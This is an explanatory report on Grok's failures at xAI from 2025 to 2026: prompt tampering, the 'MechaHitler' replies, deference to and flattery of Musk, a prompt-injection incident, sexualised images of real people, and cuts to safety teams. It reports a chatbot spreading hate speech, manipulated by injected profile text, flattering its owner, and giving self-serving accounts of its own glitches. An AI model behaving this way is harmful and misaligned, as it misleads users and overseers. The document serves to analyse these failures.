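At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player's pay, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. When users objected, it apologised and then often returned to the subject.

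xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had got around the company's existing review process. xAI did not name this person. It also did not explain how someone could change the prompt without anyone noticing at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out.

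The technical part of xAI's explanation fits Grok's behavior, because an unconditional instruction about South Africa also applies to a question about baseball. In an article reposted by State of Digital Publishing, researchers report getting similar replies by putting an instruction to treat the genocide claims as true before their own questions. Grok did not follow its instruction very well. In one reply that Czopek quotes, it added that South African courts had called the story "imagined".

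On 15 May Grok also said it was "skeptical" that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the tampering, which reportedly included an order to doubt mainstream accounts. But the prompt that xAI published the next day, after undoing the tampering, still included such an order for the X bot, according to a copy in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025): "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." xAI's approved wording may therefore have been partly to blame, although it did not always have this effect, since within a week Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

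xAI promised three changes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch problems that automated systems missed.

All three were process changes, and they addressed the fault better than anything xAI had said in February.

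### Sixteen hours in July

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence. He promised a new version and asked people on X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train it on. The submissions included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke is harmless.

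The events of early July, in Pacific time, come from The Verge's report and xAI's later statement:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk says xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 4 to 6 July | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood |
| 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds new lines to the published prompt, including one about "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | An update to other code brings back old instructions |
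| 8 July, morning | Staff notice offensive replies |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI switches off the bot on X |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and explains |

On 8 July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Hitler, and when asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

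xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed an update to code that runs before the bot writes its reply. The update had added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that the company had retired. To find out which of them mattered, staff ran what engineers call ablations, in which they remove parts of a system and check whether the fault goes away. They identified three instructions:

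- Grok should "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and match them in its reply.
- It should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to make its replies engaging. They also made it reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

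### How matching a tone spreads a view

The three lines can produce antisemitic replies even though none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. On X, the model's input includes the posts it is replying to, and the same words express a thread's tone and its opinions. If people are sneering at a Jewish surname, the most likely reply in the same tone is another sneer at the surname. A person could match the tone by being sarcastic about something else, but a model has to be steered away from the target as well as towards the tone.

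The other two lines of the prompt made this worse. One told Grok not to repeat what was already in the post, so it had to add something, and in an ugly thread the easiest way to be engaging is to say something more extreme than the last post. The other, about offending people, weakened a reason to hold back.

In the best-known exchange, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok called her Cindy Steinberg, a name used by a troll who had described children who died in floods in Texas as "future fascists". It denounced her and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok explained the meme approvingly. The question about a historical figure came next. By then, the conversation whose tone Grok was supposed to match included its own remarks. Bing's chatbot had a similar problem in 2023, when its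 earlier outbursts made later ones more likely, but its conversations were private and it had no instruction to copy the user's tone.

### Published prompts

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, but the lines it blamed for the July failure were not among them. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The other two lines were also missing from the version of 16 May. The full set of July instructions, which the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces, does overlap with that version. It has the same sentences about being "extremely skeptical", and one of its style rules matches the published prompt for a button that explains posts.

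The July instructions were probably left over from an earlier version of the bot. xAI published the prompts it was using, so it had no reason to include instructions it believed it had retired. Publishing the current prompt therefore could not have prevented the failure, though removing the old code would have.

Willison called xAI's manual way of publishing prompts "clearly not adequate" and suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever a prompt goes into use. That would help only if xAI copied the final text that reaches the model, because other code added the July lines. In February, users had learned about the instruction from Grok itself, which received the real prompt. Chatbots can misreport their instructions, so Grok's answers are not a reliable check, but they would have usefully supplemented the files on GitHub.

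Publishing the prompt did expose the lines that xAI added on 6 July, which The Verge reported on 7 July, before the faulty update. They told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Fortune (2025) noted that a prompt update two months earlier had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. Outsiders could therefore see which way xAI was pushing the bot. But the company had promised only to let people comment, which gave them no power to stop a release.

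xAI also had prompts outside the files it published. Some time after the Hitler posts, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions for its characters. One had instructions to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world. The description of the repository, which SpaceXAI, as xAI's GitHub page now calls the company, kept public, mentions only the chat assistant and the X bot.

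### Review and monitoring

It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the July update. xAI had promised that nobody could modify the prompt without review, but the update changed code that added text to the prompt. If the rule covered only the prompt files, it did not apply to the update, even though the update had the same effect as editing them. If someone did review the code, they missed what it would add. xAI called the change an update and never said it was unauthorised, so an employee acting alone was apparently not the problem this time.

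In the same statement, xAI says it tests changes before release, including by trying the X bot's prompt against the kinds of people who use the site. Such a test should have found the fault. After the failure, staff simulated the problem threads and within days traced the replies to three lines. They could have done this before release, but either they did not test this update or the test did not include hostile threads, which are common on X.

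Review was also the wrong safeguard against a deliberate change. The prompt lines added on 6 July matched what Musk had publicly asked for, so a reviewer at his company had little reason to reject them. The review process xAI promised in May was designed to stop a rogue employee, and it did not include a way for reviewers to overrule Musk.

Monitoring has the worst record of the three, because it should catch a fault whatever the source. The update went live at about 11 pm, and staff noticed the extremist replies the following morning. Even if they noticed only at noon, the bot kept running for more than three hours afterwards. Nobody has published the time of the first extremist reply, so the night shift may have had little to see. But a round-the-clock team is supposed to stop such replies quickly, and this one either saw them late or could not switch the bot off without asking someone.

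The July incident was therefore a clear repeat failure. Publishing and reviewing prompts might not have caught the old code, but the promised monitoring, if it had worked, would at least have shortened the 16 hours the incident lasted. In its apology, xAI said it had already added "additional observability systems and pre-release processes", but did not say what they were or who could stop a release.

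### An accident or a policy

Critics had doubted xAI's explanations since the spring. After the replies about South Africa, Sam Altman joked that xAI would surely provide "a full and transparent explanation soon". Altman runs a competitor, but journalists had similar doubts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok's answers for political reasons. Musk himself had promoted the claims about white South Africans, and in both February and May the unapproved change favoured him or his views.

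A motive does not show that he ordered either change. The May instruction was so clumsy that it ruined Grok's answers about baseball, which suggests one person acting in haste more than a plan. But xAI gave no evidence for its account of who was responsible.

For July, xAI and Musk gave explanations that do not fit together well:

- On 9 July Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".
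- PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a later post in which he blamed "a system prompt regression".
- xAI's apology blamed the old code and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".
- Within about a day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025).

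Musk's last explanation contradicts the company's, because deleting three lines would not fix a problem caused by the model's training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave an explanation that reconciles the two. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), he said that language models learn from unfiltered online text, and that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce the toxic part. Musk's post also shows that he was working on the prompt himself, days after the failure of a process that was supposed to control who changed it.

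The timing partly supports xAI's explanation. Grok's worst posts fell within the 16 hours. The published permission to be politically incorrect cannot have caused them on its own, because xAI removed it on 8 July and restored it a week later without another outbreak on that scale. The line xAI blamed in its apology did not require claims to be well substantiated.

The old code that xAI blamed cannot explain the Hollywood replies, which came before either set of new instructions. Between 4 July and the evening of 6 July, Grok told users that Jewish executives "still dominate" the big film studios and that critics saw some of the themes they promoted as subversive. Something else was already pushing Grok in that direction, perhaps the improvement Musk had announced on 4 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that Grok credited "Elon's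 recent tweaks" with having "dialed down the woke filters". That is poor evidence, since a chatbot has no access to information about how its makers have adjusted it, and Grok could have picked up the idea from posts about Musk's announcement.

A New York Times experiment is better evidence of a policy. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used. By 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave answers about as neutral as those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Grok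 still leaned left on abortion and discrimination whatever its prompt, so changing the prompt had a limited effect.

xAI therefore seems to have been right that the 16 hours of Hitler posts were an accident. But the accident happened while the company was deliberately making the bot more willing to offend, by editing prompts that are, as the AI specialist Alex Mahadevan told Czopek, so sensitive that a single sentence can fundamentally change the replies.

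### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after it had switched off the X bot. Users soon noticed that the new model looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. In one case its reasoning included the words "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". It did not do this when someone asked for the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found nothing in the official prompt that told it to consult him.

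Grok 4 likely turned to Elon Musk's opinions because it had none of its own to look up when asked for them. It could identify xAI as its maker, and it apparently treated the owner's opinions as the closest substitute. xAI admitted on 15 July that the model aligned itself with what Musk "might have said on a topic". The company added an instruction that answers should come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* noted that the same prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims.

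When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it sometimes answered "Hitler", presumably because it had searched the web and found coverage of the scandal involving its predecessor. xAI's fix was to instruct Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases (Willison, 2025). xAI later added the words "even when asked".

xAI made both fixes quickly and, this time, publicly. Both were changes to the system prompt, although Grok's tendency to look up Musk's views evidently came from the model.

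### Praise for Musk

In November 2025 Grok began posting that Musk was the best at almost everything. It wrote that he would be a better film star than Tom Cruise and "a better communist than Joseph Stalin", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. It also ranked him above Jesus morally. xAI appeared to be deleting the worst posts.

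Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". Some users were certainly trying to get absurd answers, but Engadget noted that many of the questions were straightforward. An automated summary on AllMind lists cases in which Grok chose Musk over Peyton Manning as a quarterback and over Monet as a painter, but said that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani and the gymnast Simone Biles were better than Musk. A bot that only gave users what they wanted would have flattered other people too, as ChatGPT flattered its own users in April.

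The July instruction told Grok not to take its opinions from Musk, but it did not cover what Grok should think of him. The AllMind summary also quotes Grok's public prompt as describing the model's tendency to mirror its creators' remarks as "not the desired policy" and stating that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". If the quotation is accurate, xAI knew in November that its patch had not fixed the cause.

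Grok's praise for its owner was a comic failure, but it repeated an earlier one. In July, xAI had announced that Grok should stop deferring to its owner and that the company was "actively monitoring" the problem. Four months later, users found this new form of deference before xAI did.

### Text from users' profiles

The most serious complaints about Grok in 2026 concerned its sexualised images of real people, but its text output also failed again. On 11 August 2026, Grok baselessly claimed on X that Musk watched child sexual abuse material, and it called for his assassination. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), users had got it to repeat text from their own profiles.

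The Grok account blamed a "prompt-injection glitch" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026)). Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it, so that the model acts on it or repeats it. The description seems accurate, but it came from the chatbot. In InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), Grok also calls its accusation a system error without evidence. A chatbot's explanation of its own failure doesn't commit the company to anything. In its July 2025 apology, xAI had at least said what staff had changed.

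Ten years earlier, users had made Microsoft's Tay post whatever they dictated. Grok runs on a far more capable model but had much the same weakness, publishing strangers' words under its own name. A check on outgoing replies could have caught this without knowing where the text came from, since a call to kill a named person is easy to recognise.

The 2026 failure was also a repeat for xAI. In July 2025 the company had explained that the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", and said it had rebuilt the system "to prevent further abuse". Its tests afterwards replayed the posts and threads that had gone wrong, so they would have missed text in user profiles, which Grok also reads. The two failures had different causes, and the harm in 2026 was smaller, since the users were playing a prank and the posts accused its target of something nobody had reason to believe. But Grok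 had again repeated hostile text from X, despite the broader lesson of 2025 that it should not.

The following week, some users of Grok's website got long passages of nonsense. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, relays a TechCrunch report that one of them asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs of disconnected words. The fault probably affected only a small group, and the X bot kept working normally. xAI did not answer TechCrunch. The Grok account told users that it was a rare, temporary glitch and that the official status page showed every service fully operational. When ChatGPT produced gibberish in 2024, OpenAI announced an investigation while it was still happening and later published the cause.

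In September 2026 Grok repeatedly said an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Microsoft's Copilot said there was not enough evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). One photograph is a very small test, but it involved fact-checking, the first use in xAI's July 2025 list of what people ask the X bot to do.

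## Grok's sexualised images of real people at xAI, 2025 to 2026

At the end of December 2025, xAI gave everyone on X a tool for editing photographs with Grok. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted, and it publicly posted the results. By the largest estimate, it posted about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In January 2026, X first limited the tool to paying users and then blocked the undressing of real people. xAI had blamed Grok's text failures in 2025 on instructions that should not have been in the prompt, but it blames the images on the users who requested them. Former employees say the company had relaxed its limits on sexual material months earlier.

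### From spicy mode to public replies

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy" mode on Grok's website that let users make adult images, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Musk later described the limit for American users who turn on adult settings as "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. That limit offers no protection if the tool also accepts photographs, which usually show real people.

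People were asking Grok to undress real women before the spicy mode existed. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin mention a June 2025 post about this that got more than 27 million views. A person who worked on the image generator told them that such requests had been common since the spring and that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

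The December release made the problem far worse because anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and have the altered version posted in the same thread, where the stranger and their followers could see it. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

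X's existing filters could do little about these images. The usual filter for child sexual abuse material compares each upload with a database of known illegal images, which does not include a picture that Grok has just altered. To catch such pictures, X needed software that could judge the content of new images. In a risk assessment for European regulators, X had named generative AI as a significant source of illegal content, though AI Forensics notes that the assessment did not mention Grok.

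### How many images Grok posted

Several groups counted the images on X. Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 for AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* and had a Google model label them. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the Grok account's output over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, labelled a random sample and scaled the result up to all the images Grok had made, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

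| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's output | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the total |
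| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children, 65% of the total |

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would cover Musk's picture of himself. According to Particle's news digest *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Its estimate of three million therefore does not measure the number of victims or abusive images. Indicator reported that the detection company Copyleaks, which tried to count only non-consensual images, found roughly one a minute on 31 December. CCDH's average was 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covered only the images the company observed on one day, as the surge began.

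The true number of non-consensual images is probably much closer to CCDH's figure. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts tagging Grok were replies, and that nearly all of those replies were to someone else's post. These findings cover every kind of request, including questions, but they do not suggest that many people were editing their own photographs.

The figure for children is the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the use of an AI model to judge ages adds further uncertainty. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of very young-looking women or girls in minimal clothing among 20,000. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 6,900, but his sample was not random and mostly came from before the surge.

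Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, which was under appeal in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH because of the lawsuit can use the Times estimate, which is 1.8 million even though it counts only images of women. All these estimates leave out images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

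### The changes by date

Accounts of the January changes differ by a day.

| Date | Change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image tool on X to paying users | Paying users could still undress people |
| 14 or 15 January | X stops Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Grok's separate app and website |
| Same announcement | X and xAI promise to block such images in places where they are illegal | Places where they are legal |
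| June | Explicit images that reporters had found on Grok's website disappear, and X removes links to others | Images that nobody had reported |
| By 14 October | X closes a gap in its age checks for pornography | Not directly related to the Grok images |

The first change sharply reduced the number of images, but it was a poor safeguard. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Paying customers are perhaps easier to trace, which may have deterred some people, but X was still selling access to a tool that it knew people were using to digitally undress strangers.

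The second change addressed the actual fault. X had probably begun tightening its controls before it announced the block, because the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had already fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reported that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, called the changes "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

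### Whether the limits held

The restrictions mostly worked on Grok's public X account. Conger and colleagues found a week later that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it would still put women in some other tight clothing. In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people that Grok or its users had posted on X over the previous month. Users had made them by trying to get round the restrictions. The ban had clearly failed to stop these images, but dozens in a month is a tiny fraction of the number in January.

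The limits did much less for the rest of Grok. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the announcement, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. They told it that the people shown had not agreed, and sometimes that they were shy or had suffered abuse. The results, which the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives in full, were:

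- In mid-January Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that they meant to use the image to degrade the person.
- In late January it did so for 29 of 43 prompts.
- ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance. xAI would not say whether it had changed anything in between, and answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies". The reporters did not ask for nudity, so the tests don't show how Grok would have handled worse requests. The comparison with other chatbots is the most damaging result, because it shows that companies could already build a chatbot that refused such requests.

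A reporter for The Verge found that Grok would still readily undress men, including in its private chat window on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. A rule about real people should protect both sexes equally, and the difference suggests that xAI had focused on the images that drew complaints.

In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported explicit images and videos of several celebrities and of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on Grok's website. According to Social Media Today, WIRED checked hundreds of public links and dozens led to sexualised material. Social Media Today took this as proof that Grok was still making such material, but some of the images may have predated the January limits, so the finding is better evidence that xAI had not cleaned up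 its site. The images became unavailable only after WIRED contacted the companies. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that critics blamed the platform's permissive rules.

Ofcom has made no finding on the January limits and is still deciding whether X failed to protect people from illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which Ofcom updated in October 2026, reports that some accounts without proof of age could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. Ofcom says X fixed this at once and that the gap had little to do with the reports about Grok. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled, but the update gives no results. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction,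 so its case covers Grok on X, where the limits have worked best, but not the separate app and website.

### The company's account

xAI, under its new name SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave its explanation when Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. It said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts or calls the police when users try to break its safeguards, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. In January Musk had said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes do something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately.

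Hacking is a fair description of what NBC News found in April, but not of the beginning of the episode. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple, direct requests, so users did not need to circumvent anything. The people making those requests were at fault, but the company cannot call the requests hacking.

xAI's response was not very prompt either. On 28 December Grok posted a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) pointed out that the apology that followed was text a user had asked Grok to write, and that xAI itself had posted nothing. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes another post from the Grok account, which admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone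 using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The paid limit came about 11 days after the image of the two girls, and the block about 17 days after. At CCDH's average rate, Grok produced about 270,000 more sexualised images for each day of delay.

### Documents and testimony about looser limits

xAI's own documents are the best evidence that it loosened its limits on purpose. The company advertised the spicy mode as a feature. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a waiver from spring 2025 that asked staff who trained Grok to accept work with sexual and disturbing material. They also verified source code from Grok's website in which xAI instructed a flirtatious companion character to be jealous and sexual and to keep users talking.

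Virginia's lawsuit quotes xAI's published prompts, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is under age. People do call adult women girls, and treating the word as a warning would make a chatbot refuse many harmless requests, as Gemini did when users mentioned white people. But xAI should have told Grok to refuse when in doubt, because a mistaken refusal annoys a customer, which is far less harmful than producing sexual images of a child.

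The rest relies on former employees, some of them anonymous. Three told the Post that xAI had at first advised staff to skip sexual material when rating Grok's answers, to avoid teaching it to produce more. Two said this had changed by summer 2025, and one who worked on images was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. If so, the change affected the model's training, not just its prompt. Two people said safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that the teams had trouble finding out whom at xAI to tell. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

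Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, goes further, alleging that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Both states also allege that X misled the public about its January fixes. Neither state has yet proved these claims in court. Both lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations, so they do not independently confirm what former employees told reporters.

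xAI did gain users. Average daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. That shows that the company benefited, but not that it planned to.

The evidence supports the charge that xAI chose to allow sexual content, then released an editing tool without an effective barrier around real people, reportedly after warnings. That is serious, but the evidence does not show that xAI decided Grok should undress real people. The clearest sign of a deliberate choice came later, on 8 or 9 January, when X kept the tool running for subscribers even though what it was doing was publicly known. This may have been a stopgap while engineers finished the block, which followed within a week.

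### Compared with the text failures

xAI's 2025 promises to publish its prompts and review changes to them were no help here. The lines that Virginia objects to were in the published prompts, and nobody has suggested that an employee added them without permission. In this respect the closer parallel is with Meta, whose written standards had permitted the behaviour that caused the outcry.

In 2025 xAI had also promised round-the-clock monitoring and extra checks before release, which should have helped. The images were so visible that the monitoring team almost certainly knew about them. In July 2025 xAI had switched off the X bot on the day staff noticed its praise of Hitler, but in January 2026 it left the bot's image tool on for well over a week after the first apology in Grok's name. Either the monitoring team could not stop the tool, or someone above it chose to leave it on.

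This was a repeat failure because xAI had promised better pre-release checks. It had said that it tested the X bot against the kinds of people who use the site. According to the former employee, those people had been asking Grok to undress women since the spring, so the testers could have taken test prompts from xAI's own logs.

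## Did cuts to safety and ethics teams cause the repeats?

In early December 2025, three senior employees who oversaw safety and Grok's behaviour at xAI announced they were leaving. A few weeks later the company gave everyone on X the image-editing tool that people used to undress strangers in photos. All five companies have dismissed, lost or scattered specialists of this kind, and critics often blame the cuts for the failures that followed. The timing supports the critics at xAI but much less at the other four. In several cases specialists had foreseen the problem but had no power to delay the release.

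### Why fewer specialists might mean more repeats

When a company promises to test for a problem, someone has to write the test, run it before each release and argue for a delay if the result is bad. That person also remembers why the test exists. If the company then dismisses the people responsible for this work, the next product team can repeat a mistake without knowing it was made before. Such cuts explain repeated failures better than first ones.

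In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member of Microsoft's ethics and society team said that colleagues would read the company's AI principles and not know how to apply them, so the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. The team had also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm their work might do. In an hour of play, designers might well have thought of a user arguing with a chatbot about the date.

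If cuts to safety and ethics teams cause repeated failures, the failures should follow the cuts more closely than chance would explain, and they should involve problems the departed staff would have worked on. Companies with very few safety and ethics specialists should also do worse than other companies.

### What each company cut

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. In October 2022 the company cut it to about seven people and moved most of the others to different jobs. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told them that the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside the groups building products. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining staff that Microsoft was closing the team, during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

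Microsoft replied that it had been adding people to this work for six years and that its Office of Responsible AI was still active. Its later figures support that. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI in May 2023, 129 of them full time. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the total reached 400 that year, more than half of them full time. The number of full-time specialists therefore rose by at least 50% in the year Microsoft closed its best-known ethics team. These headcounts don't show how many of the specialists sat with designers, as the old team had.

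Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. It dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Google said Gebru had resigned and Mitchell had broken its security rules. Several more leaders of the department then left. In 2023, according to Bloomberg Law, layoffs "gutted" trust and safety teams at both Google and Meta. In April 2024, Google moved its responsible AI researchers to DeepMind in a reorganisation that it presented as an improvement.

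Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most members to its generative AI products. It said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. In 2025 Meta began to automate many of its risk reviews for product changes, and said people would still judge new and complicated risks.

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to limit harm from advanced AI. The "noisy departure" of one of its leaders reopened an old argument in Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024). Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members through its other research groups. When Miles Brundage left that October, OpenAI also closed the team he led. *AI safety shake-up*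 (Barrett, 2026) reported that more safety researchers resigned publicly from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026.

xAI had little to cut. Its safety team, which was meant to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The three senior employees who left in December had overseen product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. In February 2026 Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left too. By then half of the 12 founders had gone, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*.

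Musk said some people had left in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Accused of dismantling the safety team, he answered that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026) and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. SpaceX is a poor example, because in 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among its workers, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX says it gives its staff extensive safety training.

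Former employees blamed Musk. According to Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*, one told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and another said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety as censorship. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since the small safety team had produced a risk management framework. The Decoder notes that several people who left were using money from the merger with SpaceX to start their own companies, so not everyone left in protest.

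### Which came first

The table sets the main changes in staff beside the failures on either side of them.

| Company | Change | Failures already public | Next major failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics team reduced to about seven, October 2022 | Tay, Zo | Sydney, February 2023 | 4 months |
| Microsoft | Ethics team closed, March 2023 | Tay, Zo, Sydney | Copilot's invented quotations, February 2024 | 11 months |
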